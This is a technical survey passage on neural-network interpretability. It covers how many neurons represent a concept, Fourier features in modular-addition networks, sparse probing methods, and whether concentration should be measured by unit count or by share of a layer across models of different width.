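In networks that do modular addition, researchers know what the neurons compute and can count them. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and adds the angles. The whole number *k* is called a frequency, and the network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies available. A single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out.

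Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency. That is an average of about 87 neurons for each of the five frequencies, although frequency 14 has only 44. Four more training runs with the same architecture and width produced networks that use three or four frequencies. If about as many neurons followed a single frequency in those networks, each frequency had an average of 108 to 144 neurons.

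Later work explains why a network would have so many neurons for one frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 23. It used all 11 possible frequencies, so each had about 47 neurons. Neurons with the same frequency had nearly the same strength but different phases, meaning that their waves peaked in different places. To analyse this, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that squares its input. A neuron with phase φ then adds the following to the score of each candidate answer *j* for the sum of *x* and *y*, up to a factor that doesn't depend on *j* or φ:

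cos(ω(*x* + *y* − *j*)) + 2cos(ω*j* + 2φ) + cos(ω(*x* + *y* + *j*) + 4φ),

where ω is 2π/23 times the frequency. The first term is largest for the correct answer and is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other two are noise that depends on the phase, and they cancel when the phases are evenly spread.

Three neurons are enough for this, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. In the simplified network, a frequency would therefore have about 3 sufficient units and 47 carrying units. (ReLU adds further noise terms, some of which three phases would not cancel.) The 47 neurons are more like repeated samples than exact copies, because their noise differs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if every hidden unit in this kind of network has random phases, the probability that the network adds two numbers correctly approaches 1 as the width grows.

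Other networks also cover all the frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports nearly equal numbers of neurons for each frequency in a related task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes a network with 2,944 neurons that adds four numbers modulo 47 and uses all 23 frequencies, an average of 128 neurons per frequency. Once a network covers every frequency, extra neurons should go to frequencies it already uses. The number of neurons per frequency would then grow with the width, and each frequency's share of the layer would stay constant.

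However, the architecture affects how many frequencies a network uses. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn all the frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the numbers, cuts this to a number that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 113, a layer of 512 neurons that used all 56 frequencies would have about 9 neurons for each, roughly a tenth of the 87 in the transformer's layer of the same width.

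Extra width elsewhere in the network can also lead to new features. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, kept the hidden layers at 100 neurons each and increased the representation of each input number from 16 to 128 coordinates. The networks ended up with more frequencies on average. But three frequencies were enough for a loss near zero, so at least some of the new ones were redundant.

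### Three tests for a pair of layers

These results differ too much to show what two particular layers do, so it makes sense to test the layers before choosing a score. The tests below need only the activations of both layers on the same labelled texts. The expected results are for the running example, in which 8 of the narrow layer's 128 units carry information about French and the wide layer has 16,384 units.

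**Correlation clusters** show whether a layer contains copies. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured the correlation between every pair of units within BERT and within XLNet, a language model of similar size. They defined the distance between two units as one minus the absolute value of their correlation, grouped nearby units into clusters and kept one random unit from each. With a distance threshold of 0.7, they could remove 85% of BERT's units and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy on a range of language tasks. This threshold can group units with correlations of only about 0.3, so most of the removed units were probably not copies. Width can't explain the difference between the models, because both have layers of 768 units.

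One can compare two layers by counting the clusters in each at a stricter threshold, such as a distance of 0.3. After exact copying, the wide layer has as many clusters as the narrow one. It's best to compute the correlations separately for French and other texts and then average them, because otherwise French itself makes units look alike. Two of the 8 original units, for example, have a correlation of 0.2 across all texts even though their noise is independent. It also helps to report the average correlation among informative units, since a noise correlation of 0.1 is too weak to form clusters but can greatly reduce the number of units a probe needs, as in the earlier example.

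**Random subsets** show how widely the information is distributed. One draws units at random from the wide layer, trains a probe on them, and repeats this for many draws and several subset sizes. With enough training data, the three kinds of widening would give these results:

| | Padding | Copying | Spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with 128 random units | 51% | 86% | 55% |
| Average accuracy with 8,192 random units | 83% | 92% | 84% |
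| Standard deviation between draws of 8,192 units | 5 points | 0 | less than half a point |

Copying is easy to distinguish because even a small sample contains most of the 8 original units. Padding and spreading give similar average accuracy, but accuracy varies much more after padding because it depends on how many of the 8 informative units are drawn. Another test compares 128 random units of the wide layer with the whole narrow layer, which reaches 92% here. If the two are about equally accurate, the units of both layers may well come from the same population. In Doimo and colleagues' image classifiers, random subsets larger than the clone size passed a similar test.

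**Idle units** are a sign of padding. To find them, one measures the gap between each unit's average activation on French and on other texts, in standard deviations, and compares the distribution of these gaps in the two layers. After padding, the wide layer still has 8 units with a gap of 1, and all the new units are near zero. Copying gives 1,024 units with a gap of 1, and spreading gives 1,024 with a gap of 0.09. A unit that is idle for French may respond to another concept, so it helps to count separately the units whose activation hardly changes on any text.

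This last test needs a lot of text to tell spreading from padding. With 200 French and 200 other texts, the standard error of each gap is about 0.1, so a true gap of 0.09 can't be reliably distinguished from noise. With 20,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the weak units can be detected.

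## Measuring accuracy as the number of units grows

To compare the accuracy-versus-*k* curves of two models, researchers have to produce both curves in the same way, because the choice of texts, layers and units also affects accuracy. They also have to decide whether to plot accuracy against the number of units or the fraction of the layer's units.

### Matching the texts and labels

Both models should run on the same labeled texts. The negatives (examples without the concept) matter as much as the positives. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. A unit that responds to any person's name will look like a politician unit if the negatives are random words, and so will a unit that responds to everything political if the data contain only people's names. They also found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, although titles accounted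 for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to lower the score.

The share of positive examples also has to be the same across the models being compared, because F1 depends on it. A unit that fires on 90% of French texts and 10% of others has an F1 of 0.90 if half the texts are French, but 0.66 if only 11% are. Models that split text into tokens differently can have different shares for concepts that apply to single tokens. For concepts that apply to whole texts, such as language, Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each unit's activation over the text. But these averages can't be used to tell a unit for French from a unit for French nouns.

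In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used one matched dataset for models from three families. For the concept "ambition", a language model wrote pairs of sentences with the same structure, one that expresses ambition and one that doesn't. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B (896 residual stream coordinates), Gemma-2-2B (2,304) and Llama-3-8B (4,096), probes on 80 principal components reached 85%, 86% and 88% accuracy. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The accuracy curves are therefore very similar, but they don't show how many units carry the concept, because the inputs were components rather than individual units.

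### Choosing the layer

Gurnee and colleagues probed every layer and reported the best F1 at each *k*, so they didn't need to know in advance where a model represents a concept. But taking the best layer gives Pythia 6.9B, with 32 layers, more chances to score well than Pythia 70M, with six. A later section corrects for this advantage.

The best layer can also change with *k*. One layer may have the best single unit for French, while another gives the best probe with 100 units. Taking the maximum at each *k* would then combine results from different layers into a curve that no single layer has. For a comparison of widths, it's cleaner to choose one layer per model on validation data and measure the whole curve at that layer.

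### Ranking the units

Trying every set of *k* units quickly becomes impossible. A layer of 2,048 units contains about 2 million pairs, and a layer of 16,384 contains 134 million. Researchers therefore rank the units or search for a good set by a shortcut. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods across their models and concepts, each time taking the best layer:

| Method | How it chooses units | F1 with 1 unit | F1 with 8 units | Seconds per run |
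|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | Largest gap between average activations with and without the concept | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | Activations that reduce uncertainty about the label most | 0.83 | 0.89 | 32 |
| L1 weights | Largest weights in a probe on all units, trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero | 0.82 | 0.91 | 8 |
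| Optimal sparse probing | An exact search for the best set, stopped after a minute | 0.83 | 0.90 | 53 |

For longer curves, they used adaptive thresholding, which starts with a probe on many units, keeps the units with the largest weights, retrains the probe on them, and repeats this with fewer units each time.

The simplest method does almost as well as the one that needs the most compute, but the best method depends on *k* and on the data. In this comparison, mean difference was slightly ahead of L1 weights for one and two units and behind from three units on. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison with concepts that were correlated with each other, but found that L1 weights were better for small sets and that mean difference generally overtook them between 5 and 10 units. It makes sense to run both methods on both models and use validation data to choose between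 them at each *k*.

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues considered only the 1,024 units with the largest mean difference in each layer. That is half of a layer in Pythia 70M but only a sixteenth in Pythia 6.9B. A unit useful only in combination with others is therefore more likely to be left out in the larger model.

Mean difference has another problem when a layer contains copies, because it scores each unit separately. In the layer with 128 identical copies of each of 8 informative units, suppose the 8 differ slightly in strength. The top 128 units are then all copies of the strongest one, so adding units 2 through 128 doesn't raise accuracy. The eighth distinct unit appears only at position 897. Eight units are sufficient, but a curve based on mean difference makes the concept look spread over hundreds.

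Greedy selection avoids this by adding, at each step, the unit that most improves the probe. The number of probes it needs grows with the width of the layer. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* that choosing 50 of BERT's 768 units takes more than 37,000 probes. For a layer of 16,384 units, it would take about 818,000. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, made greedy selection practical with a probe that models the activations for each label as a multivariate normal distribution. After fitting the distributions once to the whole layer, they could get the probe for any subset of units by dropping the other units' means and covariances. The probe performs badly when activations are far from normally distributed.

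*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that a high curve can reflect a good classifier instead of a good ranking. The study combined this normal-distribution probe and a linear probe with several rankings of multilingual BERT's units, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In some cases the normal-distribution probe was more accurate with a random or even reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best ranking. In other cases the two probes' roles were swapped. The normal-distribution probe was also less selective, so part of its advantage came from memorising words. Its ranking was better for small sets of units, even when the linear probe used it, while the linear probe's ranking was better for large sets.

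A comparison between models should use the same classifier for both and include a curve for randomly chosen units, because random sets can also be accurate. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) selected MLP neurons that predict whether a language model is about to give a false answer. Their selection helped for very small sets, but with thousands of neurons, random sets did about as well. In such a case, high accuracy with large sets is weak evidence of which units matter.

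### Retraining and scoring

The probe should be retrained at each *k* on only the selected units. Training one probe on the whole layer and setting the unselected units to zero takes less compute, but it can make a concept look less concentrated than it is. Suppose the 8 informative units of the earlier example average 0 on other texts and 1 on French. A probe that adds up all eight has its cut-off at 4. With only four of them left, the sum on French texts averages 4, the same as the cut-off, so the probe misses half of those texts and its overall accuracy is 74%. Retraining moves the cut-off to 2 and raises accuracy to 84%.

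The data should be split into three parts, one for training the probes, one for selecting units and one for measuring accuracy, as Stańczak and colleagues did. If the same texts were used to select units and measure accuracy, the measured accuracy would be too high, and the error would be larger in a wide layer because it has more units to choose from.

Measured accuracy can fall as the number of units *k* grows, because a probe with more weights overfits more easily. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported, for each set of units, the best accuracy that any of its subsets had reached. This is reasonable because a probe can always ignore units that don't improve its accuracy.

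### Results for seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues ran what is still the largest study of how these curves change with model size. They trained probes for over 100 concepts in ten categories on all seven Pythia models, reducing *k* from 256 to 1 by adaptive thresholding. For each category, they averaged the best layer's F1 over the concepts.

On average, concepts became more concentrated as models grew. The trend was clear for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. Concentration hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and some of the simplest properties of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

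Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. The first is that models learn features roughly in order of usefulness, so a small model has neurons for the common features, while only a large one has neurons for rarer ones. The second is splitting, in which a large model replaces one general feature with several specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters then needs more units in the large model.

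These results are for numbers of units, not shares of a layer. The largest *k*, 256, is 12.5% of a layer in Pythia 70M and 1.6% in Pythia 6.9B. If a probe for parts of speech needs the same number of units in both models, it uses one-eighth as large a share of the layer in Pythia 6.9B. So even the categories that "hardly changed" became much more concentrated when measured by share of the layer.

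F1 at a given *k* can rise with model size either because the concept depends on fewer units or because the larger model represents it better overall. The second explanation is quite plausible for facts about people, since larger models store more of them.

### When two curves coincide

A worked example shows which horizontal axis lines up the curves of two layers. As before, 8 of a narrow layer's 128 units carry information about French, with independent, normally distributed noise. This time the gap between French and other texts is 1.16 standard deviations in each unit, so that all eight together give 95% accuracy. If *m* equally informative units carry the concept, the best *k*-sparse probe has an accuracy of

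Φ(1.645 √(*k*/*m*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations, and Φ(1.645) is 95%. Since Φ(1.282) is 90%, a probe reaches 90% when *k*/*m* is (1.282/1.645)², or 0.607. That takes 5 of the 8 units. After spreading the same signal over 1,024 units in a layer of 16,384, it takes 622.

| Accuracy | Narrow layer | After padding or exact copying | After spreading, noise correlation 0.1 | After spreading, independent noise |
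|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1 | 1 | 10 | 128 |
| 88% | 4 | 4 | 64 | 512 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 95 | 622 |
| 95% | 8 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

After padding or exact copying, the accuracy curves of the wide and narrow layers coincide when plotted against *k*. After spreading with independent noise, the number of units that carry the concept grows in proportion to the width, so the curves coincide when plotted against *k*/*d*. On a logarithmic *k* axis, spreading moves the curve to the right without changing its shape.

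With a noise correlation of 0.1 within each group of 128 units, the curves don't coincide on either axis. In the wider layer, a probe needs 10 times as many units as in the narrow one to reach 72% accuracy, 16 times as many for 88% and 128 times as many for 95%. Because this ratio changes, stretching the axis can't align the curves, and the degree of spreading a comparison suggests could depend heavily on the accuracy chosen. Real layers probably resemble this case more than the two pure ones, so it's worth plotting the whole curve with each axis before reducing it to one number.

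### Summarising a curve in one number

The simplest summary is accuracy with a fixed number of units, *k*. This is standard in work on sparse autoencoders, which translate a layer's activations into a larger set of mostly inactive "latents". *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, reports accuracy with the best one and the best five latents on 113 language tasks. The result can depend heavily on the choice of *k*. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, on grammatical attributes such as tense in 36 languages. With two units, fastText's vectors removed about 31% of the uncertainty about an attribute, roughly twice as much as BERT's, which makes fastText look far more concentrated. With 50 units, the two look similar because the difference was only 5 percentage points.

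The number of units needed to reach a fixed accuracy is easier to interpret. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that about 10 units capture most of what fastText encodes about an attribute, compared with about 35 for BERT. FastText vectors have 300 coordinates and BERT vectors have 768, so these are 3.3% and 4.6% of the units, and fastText is more concentrated by both count and share. The chosen accuracy has to be well above what guessing gives. For Latin, their probes averaged just over 65%, while always guessing the most common value would have given 65%.

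Comparing how many units a probe needs to reach a fixed accuracy is misleading when one model represents the concept better overall. Suppose a layer in a small model and a layer in a large model each have 8 equally informative units, which together give 90% accuracy in the small model and 97% in the large one. To reach 90%, a probe needs all 8 units in the small model but only 4 in the large one. The concept therefore looks more concentrated in the large model, although both layers divide the information equally among 8 units.

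Researchers often try to correct for this by dividing by the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer, as *AdaptiveK* (2025) does for sparse autoencoders. Durrani and colleagues also set their threshold relative to full accuracy, as the next section describes. The correction helps, but two details matter:

- **Chance:** A probe that guesses gets 50%, which is already more than half of any full accuracy. It's better to measure how far a probe gets from chance to full accuracy. In the example, getting 90% of the way takes 6 units in the small model and 5 in the large one. The remaining difference disappears if one converts accuracies to standard deviations with the inverse of Φ and squares them, because each independent unit adds the same amount to that square. Half of the total then takes 4 units in both models.
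- **Full accuracy:** A probe on the whole layer may overfit. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Abdelwahab and colleagues' probe for ambition reached 74% with 80 inputs and only 69% with all 896. The highest accuracy at any *k* is a better reference point than the accuracy at *k* = *d*.

One can also average accuracy over the whole curve, which amounts to measuring the area under it. The choice of axis then makes a large difference, as the example with 95% full accuracy shows:

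| Summary | Narrow layer | After padding or exact copying | After spreading, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 8 units | 95% | 95% | 56% |
| Units needed for 90% | 5 | 5 | 622 |
| Average accuracy, linear axis from 1 to *d* | 94.5% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy, logarithmic axis from 1 to *d* | 90% | 93% | 74% |
| Average accuracy, logarithmic axis from 1 to 128 | 90% | 90% | 59% |

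Averaging accuracy over a linear axis is almost useless here because the curve is flat over more than 90% of the axis. A logarithmic axis gives the step from 1 to 2 units as much room as the step from 512 to 1,024, so the average changes when the concept is spread over more units. If the axis runs to *d*, padding raises the average by lengthening the flat part. Ending both curves at the same *k* prevents this but ignores any accuracy the wide layer gains beyond *k*.

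Accuracy also stops rising once a probe classifies nearly everything correctly, even if more units would make it more certain. For compound words in Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues plotted the probe's loss, which also depends on how confident its answers are. The loss fell as a power of *k* up to a fairly sharp bend, after which more units made no difference. They think the bend may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound word. The value of *k* at the bend would be a natural score for comparing layers of different width, though they tested it only in the early layers of one model.

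### Removing units to find copies

All the summaries above measure how few units are sufficient. To find out how many carry the concept, one can do the opposite: remove the most useful units, retrain the probe on the rest and plot how accuracy falls. In the worked example, the fewest removals that bring accuracy below 90% are:

| | Narrow layer | After padding | After exact copying | After spreading, independent noise |
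|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sufficient for 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 622 |
| Removals needed to fall below 90% | 4 | 4 | 512 | 403 |

Copying and padding give the same result in the first row but very different results in the second, because copying loses nothing until every copy of a unit is deleted. The two rows together distinguish all three ways of widening the layer. In practice, one can find the smallest set of units that gives 90% accuracy, delete it, and repeat until no such set is left. This takes one round after padding or spreading and about 200 after copying.

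Recent work suggests that when a small set of neurons is enough to predict a concept, other neurons often carry nearly the same signal. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained L1 probes on all 348,160 MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B to predict whether the model would answer a question wrongly. The probes kept 4 to 10 neurons per question set, 22 in all. Of these, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe had left out. When the probes were trained with a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection appeared among the top-ranked neurons. The concept can therefore be read from a few neurons, but other small sets would probably work as well.

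*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) takes a common precaution: it repeats its selection on 20 random halves of the data and keeps only neurons that are chosen often. But if a wide layer has 128 interchangeable copies of a unit and an L1 probe picks one at random each time, each copy has less than a 1% chance of being picked in any run. The filter would then discard them all, and the most redundant concepts would seem to have no units. The paper reduces this risk with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep similar units together.

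In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained probes to tell AI-written from human text. For each of six text generators, a probe on 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 hidden-state coordinates was 87–97% accurate, compared with 91–99% for a probe on all of them. When they replaced the selected coordinates with their average values, the full probe kept most of its accuracy, so the other coordinates must also carry the information. They didn't retrain the full probe after this removal, but retraining could only have helped it. Retraining would have mattered if accuracy had collapsed, because a retrained probe might have recovered.

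Ablation experiments, such as the one on French neurons, test which units the model uses, but they can miss units that matter. In most of their experiments, Antverg and Belinkov could set 200 to 400 of the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT to zero without changing its predictions. When they zeroed 50 units related to grammatical gender in Spanish, only 1% of the predicted words were wrong. When they instead shifted the same units towards values typical of the other gender, 49% were wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model predicted the right word in the wrong gender.

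### One concept or several

The earlier "athlete" example showed that a curve can't distinguish superposition from composition, in which a concept is built from simpler ones that each have their own unit. "Athlete" is a union of narrower concepts, but a concept can also be an intersection of broader ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

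Activations can sometimes distinguish a union from superposition. In a union, usually only one of the neurons fires for each example, whereas in superposition several fire together. This check fails for the soccer player, which is a union whose three neurons all fire together.

F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that the probe finds. High precision with low recall suggests that a unit represents something narrower than the label, and the reverse suggests something broader or a polysemantic unit. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to most verbs but not to passive ones, so it had high precision and low recall as a verb detector.

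This ambiguity affects comparisons of width because a larger model may split a concept into several narrower ones, so that a probe for the original concept has to combine their units. For example, a probe for capital letters might need one unit in a small model and five in a large one. The broad concept is then less concentrated in the large model, but each narrower concept may still sit on a single unit. This can be tested by labelling abbreviations, constants and words capitalised for emphasis separately, then measuring how accuracy grows with the number of units for each label in both models. If one unit is enough for each label in the large model, the extra units reflect a finer set of concepts.

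## Choosing between a number of units and a share of the layer

Published studies report both numbers of units and shares. Results for four early language models show how far apart the two scores can be.

### Four early language models

Durrani and colleagues trained linear probes for four tasks that label every word in a sentence. Part-of-speech tagging is the simplest. Semantic tagging assigns categories of meaning such as "location", chunking groups words into phrases, and CCG supertagging describes each word's grammatical role in detail. The models were BERT, XLNet, ELMo (a recurrent network, which reads words one at a time) and T-ELMo (a transformer version of ELMo).

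For each task, they trained a probe on all the units in a model and ranked the units by their weights. They then retrained the probe on the top 1% of units, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the full probe's.

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
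| Semantic tagging | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

BERT and ELMo need almost the same number of units for part-of-speech tagging and chunking, but ELMo needs about three times as large a share. On supertagging, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders, because BERT needs about 1.5 times as many units as ELMo, while ELMo needs more than twice as large a share. Durrani and colleagues emphasise the number of units, and note that the models mostly needed comparable numbers whatever their size.

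These figures are for whole tasks, and each task covers many concepts, such as the 45 part-of-speech tags. BERT and XLNet tie on every task, but XLNet uses far fewer units for each tag, because its tags share fewer units. A single concept such as "this word is an adjective" may well be more concentrated in XLNet than in BERT, both by number of units and by share of the layer.

### The search step and the accuracy threshold

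Durrani and colleagues added 1% of the model's units at each step, which is about 100 units in BERT and 31 in ELMo. Their figure of 400 for BERT therefore means that the true number lies between 300 and 400, while ELMo's lies between 338 and 368. Because these ranges overlap, the part-of-speech results don't show which model needs fewer units, but they do show that ELMo needs a larger share (11–12% against 3–4%).

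Increasing *k* by a fixed number of units at each step would have the opposite problem. Fifty units are 0.5% of BERT's units but 1.6% of ELMo's, so the share would be less precise in the smaller model. It's better to multiply *k* by the same factor at each step, such as 1.1, so that both the number and the share have the same relative precision in every model.

The accuracy threshold matters even more. When Durrani and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by two percentage points instead of half a point, supertagging took 698 units in BERT, 734 in XLNet, 716 in T-ELMo and 675 in ELMo. This removed the large gap at the stricter threshold, where T-ELMo had needed far more units than the other models.

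T-ELMo's accuracy on supertagging rose from 89.8% with 716 units to 91.4% with 2,365, so each extra tenth of a point took about 100 units on average. Where the curve is this flat, a small random change in measured accuracy can change the number of units needed by hundreds. But a looser threshold sometimes makes the numbers for different models less similar. For part-of-speech tagging, loosening it raised the ratio of BERT's units to ELMo's from 1.1 to 1.6, with BERT needing 250 units and ELMo 153.

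### The growth exponent

A number of units and a share of the layer correspond to two assumptions about how concepts use extra width. To see what lies between them, suppose that the number of units needed, *m*, grows as a power of the width:

*m* = *C* *d*^*a*

Here *C* is a constant and *a* is the growth exponent. The share of the layer is *m*/*d*, which equals *C* *d*^(*a* − 1). If *a* is 0, the number stays constant as layers get wider, and if *a* is 1, the share does. In the running example, a concept needs 8 of 128 units in a narrow layer. In a layer of 16,384 units, it would need:

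| Growth exponent | Units needed | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 27 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 0.55% |
| 0.75 | 304 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1,024 | 6.25% |

When the exponent *a* is between 0 and 1, the number of units rises with width and the share of the layer falls, so the concept looks less concentrated by number but more concentrated by share. For example, if *a* is 0.5, an eightfold increase in width multiplies the number by 2.8 and divides the share by 2.8. If *a* is negative, the concept is more concentrated in the wider layer by both scores, and if *a* is above 1, it is less concentrated by both.

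Two layers are enough to calculate an exponent:

*a* = log(*m*₂/*m*₁) / log(*d*₂/*d*₁)

The choice between a number of units and a share of the layer can depend heavily on the threshold, as Durrani and colleagues' results for supertagging show. T-ELMo has 2.33 times as many units as ELMo. At the stricter threshold it also needs 2.33 times as many, so the exponent (with the total number of units in place of *d*) is 1.0, which supports comparing shares. At the looser threshold it needs only 1.06 times as many, so the exponent is 0.07, which supports comparing numbers.

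The earlier example of spreading with a noise correlation of 0.1 behaves similarly. Its exponent is 0.47 at 72% accuracy, 0.57 at 88% and 1 at 95%, so an exponent means little without the accuracy at which it was measured. Correlated units might explain the T-ELMo result too, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell.

The exponent is also less precise when the widths are closer together. If each of the two numbers could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25, the exponent could be off by about 0.2 when one layer is 8 times as wide as the other, and by about 0.1 when it is 128 times as wide. Checking whether the numbers follow a power law at all requires at least three widths.

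Estimating *a* from a set of models and then computing *m*/*d*^*a* gives a score with the average trend across widths removed. The score can therefore be used to identify a model that is unusually concentrated for its width, or a concept that departs from the trend of the others, but not to test whether concepts in general become more concentrated as layers widen.

### Dividing by the size of the whole network

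Durrani and colleagues divided by the number of units in the whole model, which depends on its depth as well as its width. BERT's layers are narrower than ELMo's (768 units compared with 1,024), but BERT has more units in total because it has 13 layers and ELMo has 3.

Dividing the number of selected units by the width of one layer reverses the ranking of BERT and ELMo for part-of-speech tagging. BERT's 400 units would fill 52% of a BERT layer, and ELMo's 368 would fill 36% of an ELMo layer. The task now looks 1.4 times as spread out in BERT as in ELMo, although it looked three times as spread out in ELMo before. The selected units come from several layers, so these percentages are not the share of a layer that the task actually uses. Measuring that share would require a separate accuracy curve for each layer.

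Extra layers in a transformer probably partly duplicate the others, because the residual stream carries much the same information from one layer to the next. Adding layers would then leave the number of units a probe needs about the same but reduce their share of the network, even if no layer became wider.

Depth matters when comparing small and large language models because it usually grows with width. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.52. The number of parameters in one transformer layer is roughly proportional to the square of its width, so depth would grow as width to the power 0.52, and the total number of units as width to the power 1.52. A model with twice the width would have almost three times as many units.

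In Pythia, depth grows even faster. Suppose a concept needs 100 MLP neurons, all in one layer, in both Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B. Their share of the layer falls by a factor of 8, from 4.9% to 0.6%, while their share of the network falls by a factor of 43, from 0.8% to 0.02%.

A growth exponent also depends on how size is measured. A number that grows in proportion to width has an exponent of 1 when size is measured by width, but only about 0.66 when it is measured by the total number of units. By the same conversion, the exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 that Dravid and colleagues found for matched neurons would be about 0.8 to 1.1 for width. So the share of the whole network can fall while the share of each layer stays constant.

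This is another reason to measure the concept in a single layer of each model and divide the number of units by that layer's width. If the units come from the whole network, the number of layers and their width should appear alongside the share, which also makes mistakes easier to find. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports 917,000 neuron features for Llama-3.1-8B, but 32 layers of 14,336 neurons make only 458,752. Any share calculated from the larger total would be half as large.

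### Studies that fix the number in advance

Durrani and colleagues measured how many units a probe needs. In many other studies, researchers choose a number or percentage of units in advance and then observe what those units can do. Applying the same choice to models of different sizes means assuming a value for the growth exponent.

Using the same number of units in every layer treats models as equivalent if *a* is 0. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps the 32, 64 or 128 most active neurons in every model. This top-*k* rule adapts to the scale of the activations, which can grow tenfold from early to late layers, but not to the width of the layer.

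The same paper also tests single-neuron probes on 113 tasks and scores them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5. The average AUC was 0.811 in Qwen 3 1.7B, 0.833 in the 4B version and 0.851 in the 8B version. It also rose with size in Gemma 3 and from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B. Measured by number of neurons, concepts therefore seem slightly more concentrated in the larger models. As with the Pythia curves, part of the increase could be because the larger models represent the concepts better overall.

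A number of units also depends on how the units are counted. Arora and colleagues report that about 200 MLP neurons are enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B almost perfectly. They count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of different neurons may be lower. These different neurons make up at most 0.04% of the neurons in the model.

Whether we compare numbers of neurons or shares of the layer hardly matters when the layers have similar widths. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on one layer in each of four models to predict wrong answers to medical questions. Probes on random sets of about 300 or more neurons did as well as probes on selected sets. The layers have 11,008 or 14,336 neurons, so 300 neurons are 2.7% of the narrower layers and 2.1% of the wider ones.

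A fixed number of units is also reasonable for comparing methods within one model. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) compares methods of choosing neurons by changing the same number of neurons for each method. But one number may not suit every task, even within a model. In Llama 2 7B, changing 500 neurons improved commonsense reasoning about as much as changing 1,200 improved sentiment classification.

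### Studies that fix the percentage in advance

Using the same percentage of every layer treats models as equivalent if *a* is 1. *EffiEval* (2025), a method for choosing test questions for language models, takes the most active 0.1% of neurons in each layer, on the grounds that this reduces discrepancies between architectures. A fixed percentage selects more neurons from wider layers, but whether those neurons play a comparable role in each model has to be tested.

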